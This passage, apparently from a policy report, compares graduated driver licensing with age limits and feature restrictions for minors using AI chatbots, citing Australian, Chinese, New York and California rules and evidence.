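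Barnes and colleagues found no reliable jump in daily social media use at age 16, but their study had little chance of detecting one. They estimated that the rule cut the share using social media every day by 5 percentage points at the threshold, with a 95% confidence interval from a 92-point fall to an 83-point rise, which rules out almost nothing. The estimate rests on 49 people just under 16 and 38 just over, and the researchers had planned for a drop from 90% to 45%, far more than the rule achieved. Some of those just over 16 had also been under the rule until a few weeks before, which would shrink any jump.

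The simpler figures suggest a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. But eSafety's larger survey found no change in how often children used social media, and Barnes's sample came partly from advertisements and mailing lists, so it may not represent Australian teenagers.

Both studies looked for a shift towards AI. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, assistants or companions. In Barnes's survey, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they were spending less time with AI companions since the rule began, and only 8% to 12% said they were spending more. These figures don't show that the rule caused the fall, because they include people over 16, whom it doesn't affect. But there is no sign that Australian teenagers replaced social media with companions in the first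 three months.

### Enforcement since March 2026

The regulator, eSafety, blamed the platforms and said in its March compliance update that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (eSafety, 2026). In June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let eSafety demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that Australia would sue over the same five platforms (The News International, 2026). Australia's highest court heard challenges to the law itself in early November (McGuirk, 2026).

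Meanwhile the rule seems to have had little effect. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 78% of under-16s still used social media platforms about six months after the rule took effect, according to a survey by Pureprofile, a commercial research company. Only 31% had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. Pureprofile also described children moving to YouTube Kids and Discord. eSafety's six-month and twelve-month surveys will be more reliable, and they may show whether the threat of court action made platforms check more users' ages.

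Low compliance in the first months doesn't prove that age limits can't work online. If half of the teenagers with accounts have never faced a check, Australia has mostly tested what happens when companies don't check ages, and has learned much less about how many teenagers would get past a check that everyone had to take.

### Separate codes for AI companions

The under-16 rule covers services where users interact with each other, so an app that only lets a teenager talk to a chatbot falls outside it. Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes instead, which technology companies drafted and eSafety registered in September 2025. Since the codes took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots must use age checks to keep under-18s out of sexual conversations and away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The maximum penalty is again A$49.5 million.

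A 15-year-old in Australia therefore isn't allowed to have an Instagram account but is allowed to talk to an AI companion that avoids these subjects. This is closer to the filtered teenage version that Character.AI abandoned than to the ban that replaced it. The codes don't address attachment, the concern that Character.AI raised when it said chat might affect teenagers even with perfect filters. No published study seems to show whether the codes have changed what teenagers encounter. eSafety's follow-up survey found no change in chatbot use, but it went out just as the codes began, so it can't show their effect.

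### China's game limits

Chinese regulators started from a stronger position than Australia's. From November 2019 every online game company had to register players under their real names. A Chinese identity number contains its holder's date of birth, so a company that checks the number doesn't have to estimate age from a face. But a child can still play on a parent's or grandparent's account. Tencent, the country's largest game company, responded in 2021 by asking for face scans from some players who were using adult accounts at night.

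China's 2019 rules allowed under-18s to play online games for an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A normal week's allowance fell from ten and a half hours to three. The limits are the same for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old.

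Two other Chinese measures loosen limits in steps as minors get older. The 2019 rules capped how much minors could spend on games. In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft for a "minor mode" on phones and other devices, with daily limits on total use.

| Age | Monthly spending on a game service, 2019 rules | Daily device time, 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
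| Under 8 | None | 40 minutes |
| 8 to 15 | 200 yuan | 1 hour |
| 16 and 17 | 400 yuan | 2 hours |

The draft also blocked use from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and sorted content into five age bands, starting with under-3s. PocketGamer.biz described the device limits as already in force, but in 2023 they were only a proposal. The final guidance came out in November 2024. The mode is a set of controls that parents can switch on, so its reach depends on how many do, as with ChatGPT's quiet hours.

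### Seven billion hours of play

The best test of the Chinese limits uses records of play rather than teenagers' own reports. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) used anonymous data from Unity, which makes software for building games. The data covered 2.4 billion player profiles, over a million games and about seven billion hours of play in China, from the 11 weeks before the 2019 rules and the 11 weeks after. The researchers counted play as heavy if someone played for more than four hours a day on six days of a week.

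Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of profiles in an average week to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play rose by as much or more over the same weeks in countries as different as Belgium and Russia, so Zendle and colleagues don't conclude that the rules backfired. When they followed 10,000 regular players individually, they again found no fall, and the stricter 2021 rules produced no visible drop either.

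The result is weaker evidence against the limits than it seems, because the data don't include ages and most players are adults, to whom the limits don't apply. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If that share also held for the games in Unity's data, a rule that halved minors' play would have cut total play by about 3%. Average play rose by 7% anyway, which could easily have hidden a fall of that size. Before looking at the data, the researchers had also decided to count a change in heavy play as meaningful only if it was about as large as a doubling of the odds. A rule for minors could halve heavy play only if minors made up at least about half of all heavy players.

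Unity's data also come mainly from small developers. Tencent says it complies with the limits, but it is harder for the authorities to police thousands of tiny companies. Teenagers may therefore have played less on the big services and more on the small ones. Zendle and colleagues consider this plausible but warn against inferring it from such a small rise. They found that new accounts fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million, though children who borrowed an adult's account wouldn't have created one.

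So the study casts doubt on the idea that the limits transformed Chinese gaming, but it doesn't show whether a typical 14-year-old played less, or by how much. There is similar but weaker evidence from South Korea, which barred under-16s from online games between midnight and early morning from 2011 to 2021. An analysis of players' self-reports suggested that the curfew did not reduce playing time.

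### China's draft rules for human-like AI

In December 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with their users. The rules would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use such a service for emotional companionship. Guardians would be able to see a summary of use, receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit time and spending. Providers would also have to try to recognise minors who had not given their age and move them to a minor mode, and users could appeal against mistakes. The final rules may differ from the draft.

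The draft would create something like a learner stage, with a parent's permission and continuing supervision, and add a version of OpenAI's age prediction. It wouldn't loosen the limits as a teenager gained experience. A guardian could also consent once and never look at the summaries.

### Where people go when a service checks ages

Britain is the clearest case of people leaving services that check ages. Since July 2025 its Online Safety Act has required sites with pornography to use strong age checks. Barnes and colleagues cite figures showing that visits to pornographic sites fell by 30% to 50% afterwards, a much larger effect than in Australia. They also note that VPN sign-ups surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%.

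Part of the fall therefore came from people finding other ways to watch pornography. A British user on a VPN may be counted as a visitor from another country. Others went to sites that ignored the law. In August 2025 *The Washington Post* found from traffic data that large pornographic sites without age checks had gained British visitors, while sites that had added them had lost visitors. None of these figures separates children from adults, many of whom would rather switch sites than hand over a face scan. BMJ Group quotes a warning from Amrit Kaur Purba and colleagues that social media restrictions, which Britain now plans for under-16s, may likewise reduce some harms while shifting others.

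Children who switch apps because of an age limit may not switch for good. eSafety found that downloads of alternative apps jumped when the Australian rule began, but use of them didn't rise to match. Many children probably installed an app, found none of their friends there and went back. Someone who leaves a companion chatbot has less reason to return, because using one doesn't depend on having friends on the same service. After the companion app Soulmate closed, users tried to rebuild their characters elsewhere.

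Teenagers can also avoid age limits on chatbots by running a model on their own device, an option they don't have with social networks. Many developers publish the weights of their language models (the numbers that make up a trained model) as files that anyone can download. Free software can run the smaller models on a gaming computer, and even on some phones. When a pornographic site ignores the law, regulators can still fine its operator or block its address. But a teenager who runs a model at home has no account, and after the download no company can check her age, alert her parents or notice that she has started to write about suicide.

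Few would probably go to that trouble now. Only 7% of the Australian children who kept an account had used a VPN, which is much easier to set up than a language model. But they had easier ways to get access, and more might try to get round age checks if every large service did them properly. Using an unregulated website that runs published models would take no technical skill.

An invented example shows when movement to other services would undo an age limit. Suppose 100 teenagers use a companion and each faces the same risk. After an age gate, 70 stay by giving a false age, 20 stop and 10 move to an unregulated service where the risk is r times as high. Total harm is then 70 + 10r, compared with 100 before, so the gate reduces harm only if r is below 3. If stricter checks let only 10 stay, while 60 stop and 30 move, harm is 10 + 30r, and r must still be below 3. Stricter checks magnify the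 effect in either direction. At r = 2 they cut harm from 90 to 70, but at r = 4 they raise it from 110 to 130. Nobody has measured r for companion chatbots.

### Against the driving figures

The violation rates for New Jersey's novice drivers and Australian children can't be compared directly, because one is a share of trips and the other a share of people. The drivers broke the passenger limit on about 8% of trips and the night limit on about 3%, while 42% of Australian children aged 10 to 15 had an account that the law was meant to prevent. If each novice made ten trips a week and had an 8.3% chance of breaking the passenger limit on each trip, 58% of novices would break it at least once a week. That figure would be lower if a few drivers committed most of the violations, but it would still be far above 8%.

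The New Jersey figures also include many trips on which the driver did not want to break the rule. The fairest way to compare the rules is by how much each reduced the activity it targeted.

| Rule | Activity | Change after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated licensing in twelve American states | Drivers aged 15 to 17 on the road from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m., relative to adults | −16% |
| Australia's under-16 rule | Children with an account on a restricted platform | −20% |
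| Australia's under-16 rule | Children using a restricted platform at all | −5% |

By this measure, the Australian rule did about as well on accounts as American licensing laws did on night driving, but worse on use. The comparison is rough because the American estimate relies on inferring who was on the road from who crashed and covers years under the laws, while the Australian figures cover three months and have no comparison group.

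The reasons behind the numbers probably carry over better than the numbers themselves. Parents in New Jersey usually know when the car is gone, but a third of the Australian parents whose children used social media didn't know they were using it. A state can enforce a long learner stage by withholding the next licence. A platform can do the same only if it checks age before opening an account, as Roblox does before allowing chat, and most of the Australian children who kept their accounts had never reached an age check.

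## New York and California: limits on chatbot features for minors

New York and California let minors use chatbots but restrict particular features, such as flattery, romantic talk and long-term memory, for everyone under 18, whereas Australia tried to keep under-16s off whole platforms. The two states' approach is closer to regulating how cars are built than to licensing drivers, because the duties fall on chatbot companies and the limits barely change between 13 and 17.

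### What New York bars

Both chambers of New York's legislature passed S 9051 in June 2026, the Assembly unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The bill (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026) covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. This includes ChatGPT and companion apps. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, and customer-service, research and technical assistants that can't respond on other subjects.

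The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. For example, a chatbot may not produce sexually explicit material for a minor, promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, or encourage the minor to keep conversations with it secret or avoid seeking help. It also may not prioritize keeping the minor engaged over its safety rules.

The other restricted features concern how the chatbot behaves towards a minor. It may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has feelings, or claim a personal or professional relationship with the minor. It may not flatter the minor, offer personal opinions or ask about the minor's emotions unprompted. The attorney general can restrict other features that simulate companionship.

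A feature counts as unsafe if it produces such output "at any point" in an interaction, and an opinion counts even if the user asked for it. A single lapse could therefore break the law, though no developer can guarantee that a language model will never flatter anyone. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several categories are vague or undefined. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes her question about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

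The memory rule may cause the most trouble. A chatbot may not use health information or personal matters that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Unlike the proposed EU KIDS Act, the law makes no exception for safety, so a chatbot apparently could not consider even suicidal thoughts that a teenager had mentioned the day before.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

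New York bars these features for users whose age is unknown as well as for known minors. A company may provide them only after an acceptable age check, and only if it does not know that the user is a minor. A birthdate typed in by the user is enough to classify her as a minor but not as an adult. Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

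An adult who refuses every age check gets the minors' version of the chatbot. If a permitted check wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the company has not broken the law unless it actually knows her age.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier draft's private right to sue with punitive damages, and the signed version contains neither. A court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

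The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each flattering reply counted, a chatbot that sent one teenager 40 of them in a day could cost its maker a million dollars. A court might instead count one violation per user or per feature, so companies can't yet estimate their risk. They had 65 days between the law's signing and its start on 1 January 2027.

### California's time limits and parental settings

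California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 laws on children and technology on 10 September 2026. In the CalMatters article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) reports that one law requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or keep under-16s off the platform. He reports that another puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for the same age group.

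The chatbot law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It builds on SB 243, a 2025 law that required companies to tell users they knew to be minors that they were talking to AI, and to suggest a break every three hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first to include protections tailored to minors.

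The text of *SB 1119* (2026), published by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, sets four defaults for minors. The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

ChatGPT currently does nearly the opposite, leaving most features on until a linked parent turns them off. Under SB 1119, a teenager who wants more time has a reason to ask a parent to link accounts. A parent could keep the two-hour limit at 13, raise it at 15 and remove it at 17, so each family could run its own staged system. But a teenager whose parents won't take part keeps the same limits until she turns 18, unless she gives a false age.

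The two-hour daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots combined, so a minor who uses three companies' products could chat for six hours a day. Character.AI also started with a limit of two hours a day when it phased out chat for teenagers in 2025, but it lowered that limit over time. No published trial seems to have tested whether two hours is a sensible limit.

California also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. Some match New York's list, such as sexual material and claims to be human or capable of emotion. Others are specific to California, such as simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a company doesn't necessarily break it when its chatbot gives one bad reply.

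The table applies both laws to requests that a 16-year-old might make to a general chatbot. It assumes that California's definition of a companion covers the chatbot, and some of the answers depend on how courts read the laws.

| Request | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions as Abraham Lincoln for a history project | Probably not allowed, since Lincoln was human | Probably allowed if the chatbot makes clear that it is AI |
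| Say which of two poems it prefers | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Praise a good essay | Unclear where flattery begins | Allowed if the praise fits the essay |
| Recall tomorrow that exams make her anxious | Not allowed | Depends on memory settings and safeguards |
| Help with homework for three hours | Allowed | Stops at the time limits unless a parent changes them |

New York's law may get in the way of ordinary schoolwork more often, while California's limits how long a teenager can spend on it.

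### Alerts, audits and a possible gap

Under California's final law, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to contact a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. Lecher reports a stronger rule, that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

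An independent auditor must check each company's compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's platform sold at auction for little more than $32 million, so a company like it would almost certainly be exempt, even though its product is much closer than a general chatbot to what worried legislators.

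Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue.

California may have fewer chatbot rules for minors in the first half of 2027 than it had in 2026. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date, so the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new duties towards minors start on 1 July 2027. SB 243's suicide-prevention duty, which covers users of all ages, continues.

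### Age signals from phones and app stores

A company can comply with California's age rule by giving every user the children's protections or by finding out who is a minor, which it will do mainly through a signal from the user's device. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) covers the original law on these signals, which starts on 1 January 2027, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) covers the amended version that Newsom signed with SB 1119.

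When a parent sets up a phone for a child, the operating system must prompt for the child's age or birthdate. When the child downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request an age signal, and the system returns one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. The developer must rely on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the age is wrong.

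The developer never receives a face scan, an identity document or the exact birthdate. A parent enters the age only once, which should help parents who don't know which chatbots their child uses. By 1 July 2027, operating systems must add the same option for devices set up before 2027.

California's law does not require anyone to verify the birthdate entered on a device. A 15-year-old who sets up her own laptop can enter an adult's birthdate, and every app would then receive the wrong age bracket. The signal also describes the device's main user, so a child who borrows her father's tablet appears to be an adult. Someone in New York who enters an adult age is limited to the features allowed for minors until she passes a stronger check, while apps in California would usually rely on the age bracket the device sends.

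The digital rights group EFF (2026) opposed the amendments in a May letter that cited reports about the law's effect on Linux and other open-source operating systems. The final version exempts people who distribute a system under a licence that lets others copy, change and share it. This protects volunteer developers, but some computers will send no signal as a result. A company would then have to establish the user's age in another way or apply the children's protections.

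### What the twelve state laws share

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. It covers New York's and California's earlier laws because both governors signed the new ones afterwards. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

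All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All except New York's earlier law and Rhode Island's also impose duties towards minors, usually to take reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation and to provide parental controls.

The laws differ most in how companies must establish a user's age. Most protections for minors apply only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, so a company that doesn't ask users their age may have fewer obligations. Colorado requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating age. Georgia also requires them, but only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

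Connecticut comes closest to a ban. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that the company could reasonably foresee engaging in certain harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he did not want to effectively ban the technology for minors. In his veto message, he promised a bill the following year to let young people use AI safely (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026).

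### Congress

Federal law could replace these differing state laws, but Levy describes Congress as doing little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require companies to verify users' ages and forbid them to offer AI companions to minors. Neither the GUARD Act nor another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, appears to have become law by early December 2026.

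States have also used older consumer-protection laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Such cases could change a product without a new chatbot law, though they usually take years.

### One group from 13 to 17

Almost all these laws treat everyone under 18 alike. SB 1119 makes two small exceptions at 16. Companies must let parents block a child under 16 from a chatbot altogether, but they don't have to offer that control for older teenagers. The law also seems to let companies with effective safeguards turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. A 16-year-old has the same default time limits as a 13-year-old.

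CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, suggested to New York's legislators that the law should cover only children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old playing games. That difference is real, but the change would remove every teenager from the law, including the 14-year-olds most drawn to companion chatbots.

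If legislators instead split minors into two groups at 16, they could loosen some limits before adulthood. A 17-year-old could use a chatbot that gives opinions, plays historical characters and remembers conversations, at an age when a parent might still notice a problem. Under New York's law, she gets all of these features at once when she turns 18. A boundary at 16 would also let researchers repeat the comparison that Barnes's team tried in Australia.

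California could easily add such a step because its device signals already separate ages 13 to 15 from 16 and 17. It would be harder in states that rely on face scans, which often put people in the wrong tier when tiers are narrow.

The main drawback of loosening the limits for older teenagers is that it would protect them less, with little evidence that they need less protection. At the signing of New York's bill, Governor Hochul read a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Legislators could reduce this drawback by loosening only the limits on opinions, role-play, memory and time, and keeping the rules on sexual content, self-harm and secrecy the same until 18, but they would still have to guess where to draw the line.

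### Bans, design duties and objections

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, and Common Sense Media want to bar minors from AI companions because they consider attachment to a companion dangerous in itself. Common Sense Media has also supported partial measures, including S 9051, which its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the country's strongest AI safety bill for children. Earlier in 2026, the group and OpenAI drafted a California ballot measure with a broad set of chatbot rules, but both dropped it after other child-safety groups criticised the measure and how it had been proposed.

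Others put more weight on design duties or tools for parents. They include the consumer group Public Citizen, the law professor Gaia Bernstein, writing for the Brookings Institution, and the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Their approach keeps the benefits of chatbots for teenagers who use them well. OpenAI supported SB 1119 on similar grounds, saying it combined strong protections with access to useful tools. That support is some evidence that the largest companies can afford to comply, but startups may not be able to. The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on them.

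EFF and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object on speech and privacy grounds. EFF, which raised similar objections to the EU KIDS Act, urged Newsom to veto the social media law, arguing that it defined addictive features so broadly that the law would amount to a ban for under-16s. The privacy objection is stronger against New York's chatbot law than against California's device signal, because adults in New York must pass an age check to get the full product.

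### Why courts treat a chatbot differently from a car

A state can set a driving age, a curfew or a passenger limit with little legal risk, because judges treat driving as a privilege that a state may license and ask only whether the rule has a reasonable basis. But a chatbot produces words, and the First Amendment limits government control over what people, including minors, say and read. A state that restricts speech because of its content usually has to show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary.

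The Supreme Court applied that test to children's entertainment in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on studies that found correlations between games and aggression, but the Court held that they did not show causation. Most of the evidence on companions has the same weakness. The Court also rejected the argument that the law merely supported parents, reasoning that the state had imposed its own judgment and left parents only a veto. Opponents could make the same objection to California's time limits, which apply unless a parent lifts them.

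The bans on sexual chat with minors are probably the parts of both states' laws least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. It applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because minors have no right to see that material and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

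The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer family's case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that it was. She let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed, somewhat as if the chatbot were a car with bad brakes. The company settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

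Rules on design may hold up better in court than rules on what a chatbot says. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court left most of California's 2024 law on addictive feeds in place but blocked a rule that hid the number of likes on posts, because it considered the rule a restriction on content. By that reasoning, California's session limits have a good chance of surviving a challenge, since they apply whatever the conversation is about. New York's ban on opinions looks the most vulnerable because it depends entirely on what the chatbot says.

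Age checks have also led to lawsuits. LexBlog describes claims that an app-store law restricts speech by requiring parents' consent. A federal judge blocked Texas's app-store law in December 2025, before it took effect, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age. Texas appealed. California's device signal requires an age but not a parent's permission for each app, so it should be easier to defend.

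American states could adopt graduated driver licensing first and measure its effects later. But a state that restricts what chatbots say may have to produce convincing evidence of harm before a court lets the law take effect, and some of that evidence could come only from putting the law into practice.

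## Which parts of driver licensing carry over to AI

A state that wanted such evidence would first have to choose which rules to adopt. Some graduated driver licensing (GDL) rules suit chatbots, image generators and agents much better than others.

| Part of GDL | Evidence from driving | AI counterpart | Closest case | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting age | Later permits and licences go with fewer fatal crashes at 15 to 17 | Minimum age for a feature | Character.AI's age gate at 18 | In part: it delays use but is easy to evade |
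| Supervised period | Learners rarely crash, but requiring more practice hours has no proven benefit | A parent sets up the account and approves some actions | The EU's proposed mini accounts | In part: it suits agents better than private chat |
| Minimum time in a stage | Crashes at 16 were 40% lower under programmes with a 12-month permit | Months of use before the next features open | None; Roblox and ChatGPT go by age | In part: only where use teaches something |
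| Limits on risky conditions | Night and passenger limits go with fewer crashes at 16 | Limits on late hours, long sessions, memory and role-play | California's default limits | Carries over, once someone finds out which conditions are risky |
| Test or course | Courses improve knowledge but have not cut crashes | A literacy module before access | Birt's proposed learner's permit | Fails on present evidence |
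| Clean record before moving up | Crashes at 16 were 21% lower under programmes that required one | No serious misuse before the next stage | None | In part: for images and agents, not companions |
| End of limits | Fatal crashes may rise at 18, when most state limits lapse | Features open in steps instead of all at 18 | Roblox's age bands | Carries over |
| Enforcement | Most New Jersey trips kept to the limits, though police seldom cited violators | The service refuses the feature | Roblox's age check before chat | In part: only on services that check |

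The 40% and 21% figures come from NHTSA, which pooled 14 studies. States introduced several rules together, so each figure describes a whole programme, not just the rule beside it.

Limits on risky conditions are the most promising part of driver licensing to copy. Driving researchers knew which conditions to limit because they could sort crashes by hour and by passenger, but nobody has published a similar breakdown for chatbots. A large chatbot company could probably produce one within months, for example by checking whether messages about self-harm are more common after midnight or late in long sessions.

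A minimum time in a stage had the best support of any rule in Masten's data, but it may work mainly because drivers are older when they move on. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found no link between a longer permit period and fatal crashes after accounting for the later licensing it caused. If so, six months in a beginner's tier would do no more for a 15-year-old than waiting six months. For AI companions the rule could backfire, because a teenager who needed months of use to get a better companion would have a reason to use one more.

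The best evidence for a course comes from Ohio, where applicants under 18 had to take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of lessons on the road, practise for 50 hours and hold a permit for six months. Walshe and colleagues found that these drivers crashed less in their first year with a licence, with about 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers licensed at 16, 158 at 17 and 180 at 18. After adjustment for local income and education, time on a permit and test performance, the gap between those licensed at 16 and at 18 was 19%. But the 18-year-olds were exempt from all of these requirements, so the lessons may account for little of the difference. A few quiz questions about fake images, which is roughly what Birt proposes, are also very different from eight hours of driving with an instructor.

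An AI company could check whether a teenager has a clean record more easily than the police, who miss most traffic violations. A boy who tries to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph has done something clearly wrong, and the company could delay his next stage of access. It is hard to say what would count as a violation with a companion chatbot. If telling the chatbot about self-harm delayed a girl's progress, she would learn to keep quiet about it.

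### Where the comparison breaks down

Masten could count the young drivers involved in fatal crashes in every state over a 22-year period because police everywhere record such crashes. Most harm from AI goes uncounted. For example, a hospital that treats a girl for self-harm is unlikely to record whether she had been confiding in a chatbot, and a fake nude may never become known outside the school.

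California has taken a step towards such records. According to the text on GovBuddy, SB 1119 requires companies to give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents from July 2027. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. But the incident reports go to the company, and audit reports that reach the attorney general are confidential, so researchers would still have trouble counting the cases.

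AI products also change far faster than cars. Driving at night is much the same as it was in 2007, so a night limit that worked then probably still makes sense. A chatbot can gain a memory, a voice or the ability to spend money in one update, so a trial that ended last year may have tested a product that nobody uses any more. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) adds that regulators can't classify a chatbot's content in advance, because the chatbot composes each reply as it goes.

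California partly addresses changes in AI products by requiring companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Rules for functions such as remembering, role-playing and paying would also help, since those functions outlast any particular product.

Practice is the most important difference between driving and AI, because a learner stage assumes that practice helps. Drivers do get safer with experience. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) describes a learning curve on which crashes fall fastest in the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone, and novices of every age are most at risk at the start. Drivers learn partly from their mistakes. Simons-Morton and Ehsani are less sure about supervised practice. Nobody has established its contribution to safety, partly because a parent in the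 car can hide what the novice can't yet do alone.

Evidence from Sweden is somewhat encouraging. The country lowered its permit age from 17 and a half to 16 without changing the age for a licence. Learners who started early practised about two and a half times as much as the others and had 24% fewer crashes, after adjusting for demographic differences. However, they chose to start early, so they may have been more careful people.

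Nobody has shown that supervised use of a companion chatbot makes later use safer. It might make later use riskier, since sustained heavy use was associated with lower well-being in Zhang's survey of Character.AI users. A learner driver may be warned by a scraped bumper, but a teenager who is becoming dependent on a companion gets no similar warning, because the chatbot stays pleasant. AI agents give clearer feedback. If an agent books the wrong train, its user finds out and may check more carefully next time. A learner stage therefore makes the most sense for agents and the least for companions.

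Finally, a restricted chatbot is easier to replace than a car. A 15-year-old who may not drive can get a lift, take a bus or cycle, but none of these is a complete substitute. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* notes that few studies had measured shifts to other ways of travelling. A 15-year-old who finds her chatbot too limited can open another for free in seconds. Tech Policy Press warns that minors may abandon a restricted chatbot if they think it inferior, much as some Americans moved to sites that ignored state age checks for pornography. The younger tiers would have to be good enough that most teenagers stay in them.

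*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that many state bills copy approaches that failed on social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Australia's early results support the doubts about age limits, at least where platforms don't check ages. But parental controls fail too, because many parents don't know what their children use.

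### An illustrative scheme in three stages

The scheme below is an example of what staged access would involve in practice. There is no evidence that 15 and 17 work better than other ages, so a legislature could move either by a year.

| | Stage 1: ages 13 and 14 | Stage 2: ages 15 and 16 | Stage 3: age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | General chatbot only; no lasting character; no memory between chats except for safety and school settings | Fictional characters without romance; memory that the user can see and delete | Companions with memory but without romance |
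| Hours | One hour a session, two a day; closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Two hours a day; closed from midnight to 6 a.m. | No fixed limit; reminders after long use |
| Image generation | Pictures from written descriptions; no editing of photographs of people | Photo editing, with the same filters as for adults | Same as stage 2 |
| Agents | Reading and summarising; a practice mode with invented shops and contacts | Real tasks; the user approves messages and deletions, and a parent approves payments | The user approves everything, within a monthly spending cap |

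Some rules would not change with age. Tools would refuse to make sexual images of real people for users of any age. For everyone under 18, chatbots would refuse sexual and romantic role-play and refer users in danger to a crisis service.

Access to companion features would depend on age alone, because there is no evidence that using a companion teaches people to use one safely. Access to agents would depend on both age and experience. Adolescent beginners of any age would spend three months in practice mode before their agents could act on real accounts, so they couldn't skip the learner stage by waiting until 15. New Jersey closes a similar loophole by applying its graduated licensing rules to beginners up to 21. Adults could skip practice mode, though the company could still offer it to them.

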